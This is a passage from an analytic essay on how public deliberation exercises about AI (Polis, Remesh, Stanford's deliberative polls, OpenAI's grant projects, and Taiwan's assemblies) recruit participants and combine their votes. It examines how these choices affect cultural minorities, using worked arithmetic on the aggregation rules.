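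### Human facilitators in Nigeria, Japan and Germany

A separate project kept human facilitators and had researchers in each country adapt the event. In *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues*, Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues (2025) describe workshops they held in Lagos, Tokyo and Munich in July and August 2024. The workshops are unconnected with the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues. The 76 participants met in person, in groups of four to seven, to discuss what part generative AI should play in a desirable future.

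Each table had a facilitator who had attended two hours of training, given in the local language. Facilitators explained the tasks and took notes but didn't join in the discussion. The facilitators' guide told them to record why people held a view, because groups tend to write down a conclusion and forget the reasoning behind it. It also told them that participants' experiences mattered more than their technical knowledge.

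Participants in each group first introduced themselves and said why they had come. They then used a chatbot to write a greeting card about their city for participants elsewhere, and agreed on their own code of conduct. This opening seems consistent with Young's view that greeting should count as part of political discussion. Each group chose a topic only after these steps. They mapped its possible consequences on sticky notes, voted on the ones most worth discussing, and worked backwards from a future they wanted to the measures that might bring it about.

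| | Nigeria | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30 | 23 | 23 |
| Length | 6 hours | 3.5 hours | 6 hours |
| Payment | 37,500 naira (about $24) | 4,000 yen (about $28) | 50 euros (about $54) |
| Local news about education | poor access to basic technology and broadband | staff shortages and worries about misinformation | changes to university exams, AI learning assistants |
| Topics the groups chose | education (5) | education (3), public service (1) | education (2), public service (2), arts (1) |
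| "My perspective is reflected in the result", out of 5 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Learned how other people view AI | 63% | 91% | 83% |

The local researchers chose the news stories so that people could start from debates they might already know. On the arts, Nigerians read about a producer who had made an album with AI in three days, and Japanese participants read about copied anime characters. The country teams decided how much to pay, and each team analysed its own participants' worksheets before the teams compared results. When they merged their categories, they took care to keep themes that had come up in only one country.

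The Japanese event was 150 minutes shorter because of "differences in customs", but the detailed timetable shows that the exercises lost only 35 of those minutes. The team saved 60 minutes by having lunch during the final presentations, and another 55 by dropping a coffee break, a room change and a buffer for late starts, and by paying people after the event. Hohendanner and colleagues thought the shorter format might have made some discussions less deep, but they found no fewer themes in Japan. They still recommend six hours for future events.

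Most of the adaptation concerned examples, money and the schedule, while the rules of discussion were much the same everywhere. The organisers asked every group to pay equal attention to all its members, and told facilitators to check that speaking time was shared evenly. A table in Lagos could write its own code of conduct, but a rule that the eldest should speak longest would have conflicted with the facilitator's instructions. The same worksheets asked people in all three countries to rate each consequence by likelihood and severity, as a risk analyst would.

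Hohendanner and colleagues say their approach draws partly on the theory of communicative action by the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He describes an ideal situation in which everyone can speak freely and the better argument prevails. His work also underlies much of the deliberative theory that Young criticised. Researchers from three countries can sincerely share this ideal. Nobody asked the participants whether they shared it too, although they may well have.

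The team saw no sign that individuals had dominated the groups. It based this on facilitators' feedback, the lack of complaints in the survey and participants' high scores for how well the results reflected their own views. The facilitators were in the room and spoke the language, so their impressions are some evidence. However, they were also responsible for preventing domination, and nobody appears to have timed the speakers.

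The sample was also a fairly easy test of whether people would speak freely in front of their elders. In Lagos, 19 of the 30 participants were under 35 and none gave an age over 64. The organisers recruited mainly through universities and their networks, and at least 16 of the Nigerians, 20 of the Japanese and 18 of the Germans had a bachelor's degree. University seminars give students plenty of practice at stating their opinions in front of someone older.

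## How answers were combined across groups

When a session ended, organisers had thousands of ratings and votes and needed a rule for combining them into a result. The choice of rule matters most to people in a minority. Suppose 1,000 people vote on two statements about chatbots, and 100 of them belong to a cultural minority. Statement A has the support of 95% of the majority but only 20% of the minority. Statement B has the support of 70% of each group. Statement A wins if organisers count total votes, by 875 to 700, but statement B wins if they rank each statement by its support in the group that likes it least.

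### National averages

Stanford used the simplest approach for Meta's 2023 forum, reporting each proposal's average rating and percentage of support separately for each country. This treats each nation as a public with its own opinion, so Brazilians could not outvote Germans even though Brazil has more than twice as many people.

Within a country, the method counts every vote equally. If all 1,000 voters were Brazilian, statement A would have 87.5% support, and the results would not show that only one in five members of the minority supported it. Stanford did compare men with women and young people with old. A similar breakdown by religion or ethnicity would have been rough, because a group that made up a tenth of a country's participants would have had about 39 people in the forum, which gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points even with a random sample.

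Separate national averages also don't settle what a company should do when countries disagree. If Meta wants one chatbot for all four countries, it has to decide that itself. The findings that are easiest to quote are those with majorities in every country, but anyone who relies on them is applying a rule of their own, that a proposal passes only if more than half the participants in each country support it. This rule lets German participants block a proposal that most of them don't support, but gives no such veto to groups within a country, such as Catalans or Brazilian evangelicals.

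### Pooled and predicted votes

Global Dialogues pools all participants' votes. Participants can't read a thousand answers to the same question, so each votes on a small sample. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* how Remesh, where Konya works, estimates the missing votes. Participants agree or disagree with some answers and choose between pairs of others. The software then uses the votes of people who voted similarly to predict how each participant would have voted on the answers they didn't see, a technique called matrix completion. The published level of support therefore combines actual and predicted votes.

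These predictions work best for people who resemble many other participants. If only a handful share someone's background, and each of them has voted on only a few answers, the software has little evidence of where their opinions differ from everyone else's. It will probably predict their missing votes from the general pattern, which would make the minority look more like the majority than it is. Remesh could measure the problem by hiding some of the votes people cast, predicting them, and comparing the error rates for different groups.

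Pooling counts every person in the world equally, which is fair to individuals but gives a small group very little influence. In the example, A wins with 87.5% support to 70%. Even if all 100 members of the minority rejected A, it would still have 85.5% support.

After each question, Remesh shows participants what fraction of the group agreed with their answer, along with a selection of other answers. A woman whose answer drew on a local custom might learn that 6% agreed with her, but not whether the rest disagreed or just didn't know the custom.

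Remesh collects demographic information, so organisers can calculate support for an answer separately in each group. The Collective Intelligence Project publishes scores for how far groups diverge on an answer. Organisers can also use the separate figures to rank answers by how well supported they are in every group, a method called bridging.

### The Polis formula

Polis uses bridging to find points of agreement. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the calculation. They helped to develop the software.

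Polis starts with a table that has a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An "agree" is +1, a "disagree" is −1 and a "pass" is 0. Most people don't vote on every statement, so the software fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out people who voted on fewer than seven statements.

The software then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map on which people who voted alike are close together. It does this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. A clustering program divides the map into two to five opinion groups, using the number that makes the groups most distinct.

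For each group *g* and statement *c*, Polis estimates how likely a member is to agree:

P(*g*, *c*) = (1 + number of agrees) / (2 + number of votes)

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half before anybody has voted, and they hardly matter once a group has a hundred votes. Polis then multiplies the estimates for all the groups:

consensus(*c*) = P(*g*₁, *c*) × P(*g*₂, *c*) × …

Small and colleagues call this measure group-aware consensus, while the developers' website calls it group-informed consensus. Unlike Remesh's percentages, the measure uses only votes that people cast. The filled-in averages affect which group a person belongs to, but not how much support a statement has.

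The table applies several rules to the two statements, leaving out the small correction.

| Rule | Statement A | Statement B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all 1,000 people | 87.5% | 70% | A |
| Average of the two groups, each counting equally | 57.5% | 70% | B |
| Lowest support in either group | 20% | 70% | B |
| Product of the two groups' support | 0.19 | 0.49 | B |
| Product, if each of two groups has 450 from the majority and 50 from the minority | 0.77 | 0.49 | A |

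Under the product rule, the group of 100 has as much influence as the group of 900, so each member of the minority has nine times the influence of each member of the majority. *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit organisation that maintains Polis, presents this as protection against the tyranny of the majority. A small group united against a statement can stop it from scoring highly, even if every other group supports it unanimously.

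The product rule is slightly more forgiving of low support in one group than ranking statements by their lowest support in any group. A statement C with 100% support in the majority and 50% in the minority would have a product of 0.50, narrowly beating B's 0.49, although half the minority did not support it. If organisers ranked by lowest support, B would win by 70% to 50%.

The formula also counts passes as votes, so a pass lowers a statement's score as much as a disagreement does. This treats a pass as withheld support, which is fairly accurate when a participant passes because she thinks it rude to reject another person's idea, but not when she passes because the translation confused her.

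### Who counts as a group

The last row of the table shows how much the result depends on how the groups are drawn. The people and votes are the same as in the row above, but the minority is split between the groups instead of forming its own. Each group then has 87.5% support for A, and the minority loses its veto. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups, and its *Opinion Groups* adds that there is "no one 'right way'" to detect them.

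Grouping people by their votes has advantages. Participants don't have to declare their religion or ethnicity to a foreign website, and organisers don't have to assume that everyone in a culture thinks alike. The software can also find a division that nobody expected, such as one between parents and everyone else.

But it protects a cultural minority only if its members vote alike, and differently from others, on enough statements to stand out on a two-dimensional map. A minority that objects to one statement but agrees with other participants about nearly everything else will usually not form its own group. In a Taiwanese consultation on Uber, the map's two dimensions captured about 28% of the variation in votes, so a minority's objection could easily be in the other 72%.

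Organisers using Polis can add statements such as "I currently own a cat" to collect background information, and they could presumably do the same for language or faith. But Gelauff (2026) explains in *It Takes Three to Converse* that Polis sets these answers to zero before it forms the groups, so they don't affect who is in each one. Organisers can still use them to describe the groups afterwards.

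Gelauff analysed 119 Polis conversations, each with at least 100 recorded voters. Of the 114 conversations with a recorded number of groups, 75% had two. The software can't produce a single group, so even a population with no real division would normally appear as two groups. Gelauff is affiliated with the Stanford lab whose Deliberative Polls are an alternative to Polis, though he did this work in a personal capacity.

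The number of groups also depends partly on earlier groupings, because Polis recalculates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result. Gelauff reran the grouping on the final votes without that history and got a different number of groups, usually a higher one, in 42 of 112 conversations. He doesn't claim his numbers are more correct. But each additional group has a veto in the consensus score, so a minority that Polis had merged into a larger group might have been able to block a statement if the software had started afresh. Gelauff also couldn't reproduce the reported groups from the data Polis lets organisers download, which makes it hard for a minority to check how the software classified its members.

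A statement also needs votes before any formula can help it, and Polis favours statements that early voters liked. According to Gelauff, after ten votes a statement that everyone supported is 121 times as likely to be shown next as one that everyone opposed, other things being equal. If 10% of participants belong to a minority and people arrive in random order, there is a 35% chance that none of the first ten voters on a statement belongs to it. A statement that mattered only to the minority could therefore sink before most of its members saw it. Other parts of the formula work against this by promoting new statements and those that separate the groups. (From March 2025 to July 2026, a bug gave every statement the same chance.)

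Organisers who define groups in advance avoid some of these problems. They can list the minority as a group and calculate its support directly, provided they know about it and enough of its members take part. But listing many groups makes it more likely that at least one will show low support by chance. If a statement truly has 70% support in each of 20 groups, and 20 people from each group vote on it, the lowest result will on average be around 50%. A rule based on the least favourable group would then reject a statement that most people in every group support.

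### Methods from the OpenAI grants

The Collective Dialogues team used exactly that kind of rule. It ranked its American participants' answers by the lowest support in any group:

*b*ᵢ = min(*a*ᵢ₁, *a*ᵢ₂, …, *a*ᵢₙ)

Here *a*ᵢⱼ is group *j*'s agreement with answer *i*. Participants were grouped by age, gender, religion, race and party. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* compares this way of combining agreement to the philosopher John Rawls's egalitarian principle, which judges a society by how its worst-off members fare.

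OpenAI reported that every guideline from the process, including those on vaccine information, had over 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. This is impressive in a polarised country. It is evidence that bridging can work across parties whose members share a language, a government and many of the same news stories, but it doesn't show that the method would find equally specific agreement between Americans and Saudis.

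The team's demographic groups did not protect the few people in every session who felt strongly that restricting what an AI assistant may answer was wrong no matter what. OpenAI noted that majority voting produced outcomes these people strongly disagreed with. They were presumably scattered across ages, religions and parties, so no demographic group's support for a policy would have been low enough to block it on their behalf. Grouping participants by their votes might have identified them. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* mentions that option, but the team's experiments used demographic groups.

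Energize.AI's platform, Aligned, and another grant project, Recursive Public, also aimed to find proposals with strong support across polarised groups. All three teams treated a view as the group's own when people who usually disagree could each accept it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls this the "bridging hypothesis". It assumes that the statement acceptable to all sides is the right one to act on. Bridging doesn't help a minority that wants something the majority dislikes, such as a chatbot that refuses to discuss the minority's sacred rituals. The minority can block the majority's proposals but can't get its own adopted without the majority's support.

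Generative Social Choice replaced the single winner with a slate, a short list of statements meant to cover the range of views. It treated a fair picture of the group's differences as the group's view. The mathematics comes from research on proportional representation, where the basic guarantee is a place for any large enough group with a shared view. On a slate of ten statements, a tenth of the participants would be entitled to one if they shared a view. The minority in the example could therefore have its own statement, though a slate of five would not guarantee it one.

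There is some evidence that people like this approach. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024), in which a nationally representative sample saw summaries from different methods. Participants felt better represented by a summary based on social choice, the mathematical study of collective decisions, than by the Polis summary. But a slate doesn't settle what a developer should build. If it includes one statement in favour of a chatbot that defers to parents and another in favour of one that never does, somebody still has to choose between them or offer both.

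To measure how strongly people felt, the Inclusive.AI team gave participants voting tokens that they could spread over many statements or concentrate on a few. Suppose each of the 1,000 people in the example has ten tokens. The 900 in the majority put one token on each of ten statements, so each statement gets 900. The other 100 put all their tokens on an eleventh statement, which gets 1,000 and wins. A small group can therefore win on the issue it cares about most by giving up its influence on everything else.

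The team found that people saw a voting method as more democratic and fair if it showed how strongly voters felt and gave everyone an equal say. This reflects the norm that strong preferences deserve more weight than mild ones. Such a method works less well for people who consider it immodest to insist on what they want. They might spread their tokens evenly out of politeness, and their deep commitments would then be counted as mild preferences.

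Democratic Fine-Tuning combined answers in the most unusual way. Its chatbot summarised each participant's values on "value cards", which participants could review. The team then asked participants whether someone who moved from acting on one value to acting on another had become wiser. Their answers formed a graph, with arrows pointing from each value to those judged wiser. The team used this graph to look for the values that participants judged wisest overall.

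In this method, a value held by very few people can win if many others recognise it as an improvement on their own. No other method in the programme gave a minority that chance. But the others have to see the value's merit from a short card. Patience with a frightened child would probably do well in any country, but obedience to a religious authority might seem wise only to people who already accept that authority, and it would then get few arrows in the graph. The method also assumes that people can rank values by how wise they are, and some would rather say that different values suit different ways of life.

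Many of the grant teams found that opinions changed frequently, even from day to day. OpenAI concluded that a process should look for more fundamental values that are hard to change, and be repeated often enough to catch real shifts. Changing opinions are a problem for every method described here. If a statement has 52% support on Tuesday and 48% on Thursday, the result depends more on the day chosen than on the formula used.

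### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to turn public opinion into rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. They had to read English, although they could explain their choices in their native language. The English requirement must have excluded most people in many of the countries. Participants in Japan or Mexico were probably more familiar with American media and ways of arguing than their neighbours were.

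Each participant looked at between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible replies to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI had a language model rank the same replies according to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and compared the two sets of rankings. On average, participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

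An 80% average could hide much lower agreement among a minority of participants. If nine tenths of participants agreed with the Spec 84% of the time and the remaining tenth only 44% of the time, the average would still be 80%. OpenAI also notes that the model had learned from earlier data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the model's training rather than from the rules as written.

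OpenAI used two methods to find possible changes to the Spec. In the first, a language model examined the disagreements, proposed changes and tested whether those changes brought the Spec closer to participants' rankings. In the second, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a language model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as an indirect sign of suicidal intent in one conversation. Staff then reviewed the proposals, adopting some, deferring others, and setting others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility.

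The study focused on preferences that participants shared. OpenAI acknowledged that disagreements among them reveal "cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone", but left these to future research, so the study had no rule for resolving cultural disagreement. Where participants were divided, the default OpenAI had already written presumably stayed in place. Participants did not vote on the final proposals, and OpenAI concedes that it may have misread their intentions.

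*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by OpenAI researchers, shows what can happen to less common views when someone condenses them. It published criteria that the same participants had used to judge the replies. For each request, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10 and could add their own. After cleaning, 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria remained.

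The researchers released the data in two versions. The full version keeps criteria that contradict one another. Its scoring rule multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so 16 raters count only twice as much as one. A single participant who writes a criterion and rates it 10 therefore contributes more to the score than 16 people whose ratings average 4.

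The condensed version keeps up to four criteria per request, chosen for high ratings and compatibility. Hitzig and colleagues say that this version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants. One request asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Nearly everyone in Senegal is Muslim, and one criterion in the full version called for relevant Islamic context to explain why people there practise and accept polygyny. Another called for no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The condensed version includes neither, but it does ask for a neutral, culturally sensitive tone and some mention of gender equality. A reply could meet all four of its criteria without mentioning Islam.

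The loss hardly showed in the researchers' tests. Scores from the full version put pairs of replies in the same order as the crowd's combined ranking 75% of the time, compared with 76% for the condensed version. Because a combined ranking mainly reflects the majority's preferences, this test could not have detected much harm to a minority.

### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

From April to July 2024, Konya and colleagues tried bridging in wartime, looking for common ground among more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. They worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organisations. The method grew out of the Collective Dialogues grant project, but this setting was much harder because participants spoke Hebrew, Arabic or English, many distrusted the other side, and the organisers expected more people from one side than the other.

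Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza each held a separate dialogue before all three groups held a joint one. This let each group work out what its own members agreed on before the others could vote on it. In Global Dialogues, by contrast, participants from around the world vote on a small group's ideas immediately.

In each dialogue, a group with representatives from all sides reviewed the questions in advance. Participants then used Remesh to answer the questions and vote. The organisers selected promising answers, a language model condensed them into statements, and human experts reviewed the statements. Participants then held a final vote.

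To select the answers, the organisers used two bridging methods side by side. One was the lowest-support rule from Collective Dialogues. They worried that with many groups, the rule could exclude a good answer because the software had predicted, perhaps wrongly, that a single subgroup would dislike it. So they added the method behind Community Notes, a feature of the social media platform X that shows users' corrections to posts when people from both political sides find them helpful. It models each vote as

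vote ≈ μ + *i*ₚ + *i*ₛ + *f*ₚ · *f*ₛ

where μ is the general tendency to agree, *i*ₚ is how readily person *p* agrees with things, and *i*ₛ is the appeal of statement *s* to people on any side. The last term measures how well the statement's slant matches the person's. If Israelis love a statement and Palestinians hate it, the model explains the support by slant and gives the statement little credit for general appeal. The organisers kept statements with high general appeal and a slant close to zero, as well as those that passed the lowest-support rule.

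Palestinian citizens of Israel share a state with one of the other two groups and a national identity with the other. A model that finds the main line of disagreement might therefore place them somewhere in the middle and obscure their particular concerns. The lowest-support rule can instead treat them as a separate group whose approval is necessary.

The process produced five statements to world leaders and five to residents of the region, each supported by at least 84% of participants on every side. The organisers measured support on each side separately, so a larger delegation could not get a statement adopted simply by having more members.

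This is the best evidence in these exercises that bridging can work across a national divide as well as a partisan one. But the participants had already chosen to work for peace, and a sample of the Israeli and Palestinian publics would almost certainly have agreed on less. Konya and colleagues describe the project as a case study rather than research, with few opportunities for controlled experiments, so they can't say whether the formulas helped or whether the same people would have reached similar statements with a good mediator and a show of hands.

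### Whether the result is a consensus

Connor doubts that any formula can find a consensus. In an older view, which she traces to Habermas, people reach consensus by discussing a question until they agree. On Polis, she argues, consensus became a pattern that software finds in the votes, and she calls the results "illusions of consensus".

Her main example comes from Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small city near Amsterdam. The Netherlands has a strong tradition of governing by consensus, and Polis seemed like a good fit. The association tried it once and gave up. De la Rive Box told Connor that the statements in the trial had no substantive connection with one another, yet Polis had identified consensus relationships between them. He believes that consensus requires people to meet and talk. (He was also worried about data protection, since Polis is American.)

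This was one trial by one association, and Connor found no similar public complaint. But arithmetic supports part of the complaint. If three statements each have 70% support, as few as 10% of participants may support all three. A list of popular statements can therefore look like a programme most people share, even if hardly anyone would accept all of it. In a discussion, somebody would probably notice that two of the ideas conflict. Polis can't detect such conflicts because it analyses only the votes, not the wording of the statements. Small and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the same software works in any language.

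The Computational Democracy Project did not respond when Connor tried to contact it, but the developers' earlier writing suggests how they might answer her. Small and colleagues claim only "rough consensus" for the results. They describe Polis as producing a map of opinion for use in later stages, and in Taiwan face-to-face discussions followed the voting. They left replies out of Polis to stop individuals from dragging a conversation off topic. They also argue that Polis gives participants more control over the agenda than a survey with fixed questions does.

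This is a good answer when a discussion follows. De la Rive Box wanted to talk about the statements in person, which is close to what the developers recommend. But if a company or ministry publishes the top statements as the public's consensus and stops there, the answer is poor, and the Dutch association would be right that people had agreed only to individual sentences.

Connor's most detailed evidence concerns language models. The developers gave Claude, Anthropic's model, data from a 2018 Polis conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and instructed it to write new statements that were likely to win consensus. It wrote, for example, "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community". Residents had agreed on much more specific things. They thought too many property developers who stood to gain financially were "calling the shots" (143 agreed and 4 disagreed). They wanted officials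 to abstain from votes on projects they were connected to (509 to 23), and better traffic flow on Scottsville Road (612 to 29).

The contrast supports Connor's worry that a language model can smooth away conflict, though nobody asked the residents to vote on Claude's statements. It also weakens her argument against Polis itself, because the residents had reached these pointed and politically awkward agreements only by voting on one another's sentences.

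Konya and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by instructing their language model to preserve participants' own words and phrases, and holding a final vote. The vote would show if one side rejected a statement, but it would be much less useful for catching vague statements, because those are the easiest to agree with.

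## Processes built for one society: Taiwan, the Philippines and African makers

A bridging formula treats votes from Taipei and Kentucky the same way, which is convenient for an organiser who wants one procedure for every country. The alternative is to design the exercise around a particular society's worries, institutions and habits of discussion. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs did this to some extent, as did two of the OpenAI grant teams: Rappler in the Philippines and Ubuntu-AI, which worked with African artists and craftspeople.

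### Taiwan's first rounds

The ministry first worked with the Collective Intelligence Project in March 2023, when they ran a Polis conversation for an international audience alongside the Summit for Democracy, a meeting of governments. According to Tang, participants disagreed sharply about much else but recognised deepfakes and election disinformation as short-term risks. The formal partnership began in May.

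That summer the ministry opened a Polis conversation about generative AI to people in Taiwan. By 1 August, 403 people had cast 8,591 votes, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*. Of the 171 who voted on one statement, 88% agreed that AI standards must consider different cultures and contexts, not only the views of a single country. The participants had sought out a government poll about AI, so the figure is weak evidence of opinion in Taiwan as a whole.

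The ministry then held a workshop in Taipei and another in Tainan, with 95 participants in total. A team at National Chengchi University designed the workshops and opened each one with a short play. In one scene, a boy writes software that can alter photographs, and a bored classmate uses it to make a picture of the boy crying. The boy's parent sees the picture and angrily goes to the school, convinced that he is being bullied. The university team wanted participants to imagine another person's situation before they discussed policy.

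Participants then sat at tables of ten, each with six people from relevant communities, two experts and two facilitators. They talked first about how AI affected them personally and later about laws and other policy tools. They wrote their ideas on notes, and a facilitator turned the notes into recommendations.

Most participants had already entered the ministry's Ideathon, a competition for ideas about AI, and over 60% worked in digital technology or design. The organisers admitted that the group was unrepresentative. They also concluded that many AI questions should be answered by people with practical experience rather than by citizen consensus, which may be right for narrow technical questions.

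In May 2024, Tang told a team of British consultants and civil servants that the 2023 rounds had contributed to a constitution, or set of guiding principles, for Taiwan's own language model, TAIDE. According to the transcript on archive.tw, this brought out particular Taiwanese cultural concerns. Tang thought face-to-face discussion was better at finding such nuances, and that they mattered less for the next topic because nearly everyone had already seen a fake advertisement.

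### Who came to the March 2024 assembly

For its assembly on information integrity, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs texted 200,000 random mobile numbers from 111, a short number that only the government uses. The ministry's *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* reports 1,760 valid replies, about 0.9%. Inviting people at random was a better start than Meta's opt-in panels, but with so few replies, the people who answered could still differ a great deal from those who didn't.

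About 54% of Taiwanese workers need a computer or the internet for their jobs. The organisers tried to match that share, but among the 436 people who completed both surveys it was 93%. Only 12% had no education beyond high school or vocational school. Tang has called the participants statistically the same as the wider population, which may be roughly true of their age and sex but is clearly wrong about their work.

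"Digital practitioners" sent 573 of the 1,760 replies (32.5%) but made up 24% of those who completed the surveys. The category covers digital workers in general, and the ministry gives no separate figure for journalists. Some specialists did not come through the random texts, as the organisers planned to recruit about 50 through digital and news media companies and social networks.

On the day, digital practitioners were in 12 of the 44 discussion groups and other citizens were in the remaining 32. Separating them probably kept programmers from dominating the other citizens' discussions. It also meant that those citizens had no practitioner in their group to ask technical questions, such as whether a watermark could be removed, and had to save them for the experts.

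The ministry's account doesn't mention interpreters, so the discussions were presumably in Mandarin. Many older people in Taiwan are more comfortable in Taiwanese Hokkien, and others speak Hakka or an Indigenous language. The eastern region, where many Indigenous people live, supplied about ten participants. That was close to the region's share of the population, but a process designed for one society can still include very few people from its minorities.

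### What the assembly found

Participants spent an afternoon on four topics. The first was whether to strengthen self-regulation by large platforms or government supervision. The others were how platforms should use AI to analyse threats to information integrity, to help users maintain it, and to raise standards. The ministry counted a rating of 6 or more out of 10 as support.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
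|---|---|---|
| Platforms must disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data | 83.1% | 55.6% |
| Platforms should teach users to identify sources and AI-generated content | 92.0% | 82.7% |
| Government should suspend AI systems that violate information-integrity standards | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Government should impose large fines on platforms that misuse AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility | 88.5% | 85.3% |
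| Government should bear primary responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| Platforms should use new technology to detect AI-generated content | about 86% | about 89% |

Support fell for most proposals, and the ministry concluded that people had become more cautious. The largest drop by far was 27.5 points, for disclosing algorithms. The ministry doesn't explain this drop, but participants may have heard that scammers could use the published details to avoid detection.

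Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, reports that about 85% of participants supported stronger self-regulation by platforms. This figure is accurate but could mislead on its own, because 86% wanted the government to bear primary responsibility. At least 71% must have supported both proposals, although the first topic was which approach was preferable. These participants may have meant that neither the platforms nor the government should be able to blame the other, which would be a sensible answer to a poorly chosen either-or question.

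These percentages came from private ratings, so Tang's rule about persuading the other nine people at the table can't have decided which policies won. According to Liu, each group chose two questions together for the experts. The ministry grouped these questions into ten concerns, including how Taiwan could enforce fines against foreign companies. This is a practical problem for a small country, and American participants would have had less reason to raise it.

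### A local assembly in an imported format

The assembly used the same Stanford platform as Meta's forums. Tang gave mainly practical reasons for the choice. For a couple of thousand US dollars, officials could avoid organising a venue and reimbursing people for high-speed rail tickets, and Tang thought online discussions were much less likely to blow up. Neither reason concerns whether a speaking queue suits the way people in Taiwan discuss things.

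The university partner, National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, had run two earlier deliberations with Stanford's lab, so its team knew the format well. The project team wrote the briefing materials in Taiwan, with advice from seven scholars. But one question participants considered, whether AI should rely mainly on peer-reviewed science or mainstream news reports, was very similar to a proposal Meta's participants had rated five months earlier. Stanford's lab probably brought the idea over from Meta's exercise.

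Participants rated the briefing handbook and the session with experts 8.0 out of 10, but the small-group discussions only 7.0. They largely agreed that members had taken part equally (8.1), but were less convinced that their groups had covered the important aspects of the topic (7.0). So the platform seems to have been better at getting members to take part equally than at helping them discuss the topic thoroughly.

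Meta's small groups had scored above 8 in 2023. Taiwanese participants may give lower scores in general, but that can't explain why the same people rated the groups a full point below the handbook. The short schedule might explain that gap, because four topics in one afternoon left little time to develop an idea. The 2023 workshops had spent a morning on people's own experience before turning to policy.

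### What the ministry did with the results

On 17 April 2024, less than four weeks after the assembly, the Ministry of Digital Affairs met Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The ministry reports that all four agreed that AI should be trustworthy, accurate and secure, which required nothing of them. More usefully, Meta and OpenAI tentatively agreed to submit language models to Taiwan's AI evaluation centre. The companies also described ways of identifying AI-generated content, such as watermarks, but some of these already existed, so they can't be credited to the assembly.

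Tang said that the assembly's three main suggestions had entered the government's draft anti-fraud law. In its own report, the ministry said only that the event would "correspond to" the draft. The draft barred fraudulent content from online advertisements and required advertisers to disclose deepfaked images of people. Both measures fit what participants wanted, but officials were already worried about such advertisements, and nobody has published a comparison of the draft before and after the assembly.

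Tang later described the main recommendation as a requirement for social media advertisements to carry a digital signature showing who had paid for them. The survey results the ministry published don't include this proposal, though it may have come up in the discussions. The ministry does mention some support for a different idea, giving every user an anonymous digital ID.

The assembly also gave the ministry political support. Legislators had been asking whether the public trusted it to hold companies such as Facebook to account, so the organisers measured participants' trust before and after the assembly. The share who trusted the ministry rose by 9 points to 68%. This is encouraging for a new ministry, although spending an afternoon at an event by its invitation is likely to have improved participants' opinion of it a little.

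### Recursive Public: a Taiwanese method abroad

By 2023, vTaiwan, a community of volunteers in Taiwan, had spent nearly a decade combining Polis with meetings of the people affected by a policy. When it worked on Uber, for example, it brought together Uber drivers, taxi drivers, passengers and officials. That year, with funding from one of OpenAI's grants, vTaiwan joined Chatham House, a British think tank, and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation, to try the method on AI with an international public.

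*Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) lists 528 participants in an international group, 327 in an international youth group and 212 in Taiwan. The international group came from 52 countries, but more than half were from the United Kingdom and about half worked in or around AI. The team recruited through newsletters and its own contacts, following vTaiwan's principle that the important voices should be included, whether or not they form a representative sample. That principle works well when organisers can name everyone affected, as they could with Uber, but it is much harder to apply to AI.

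The software was easy to use in other countries, but the institutions around it were harder to reproduce. In Taiwan, a vTaiwan process normally leads to a decision by parliament, and face-to-face discussion follows the online voting. The pilot was for OpenAI and was not tied to any decision. Only the Taiwanese group met in person, with about 40 people attending. The team also wanted each consultation to build on the results of the last, which it called "recursive", but it acknowledged that the pilot was too short to test this properly.

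The project asked both the youth group and the Taiwanese group what principles should guide AI on topics that involve both human rights and local differences, such as women's rights, and whether answers should change with location. In Taiwan, 43 of 75 statements had at least 70% agreement, compared with only 2 of 51 in the youth group. People who share a society may find it easier to agree on such a question, but each group voted on its own statements, so the Taiwanese group may just have written milder ones.

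Many participants in the youth group evidently liked local adaptation unless a statement named something that might be lost. The group agreed, by 144 votes to 106, that ChatGPT should reflect religious traditions in very religious countries. But it rejected, by 207 to 55, the idea that ChatGPT should give different answers on women's rights in different countries.

The team had Claude summarise these votes. Claude sorted 54 statements into three themes and gave vote totals for each. Its "disagree" totals add up to 203, but the statement about women's rights alone had 207 "disagree" votes. The totals must therefore be wrong or measure something the summary doesn't explain. Devine and colleagues nonetheless reported strong alignment between the AI and human summaries. The two did broadly agree that opinion was divided, but a reader who relied on the totals would badly underestimate the disagreement.

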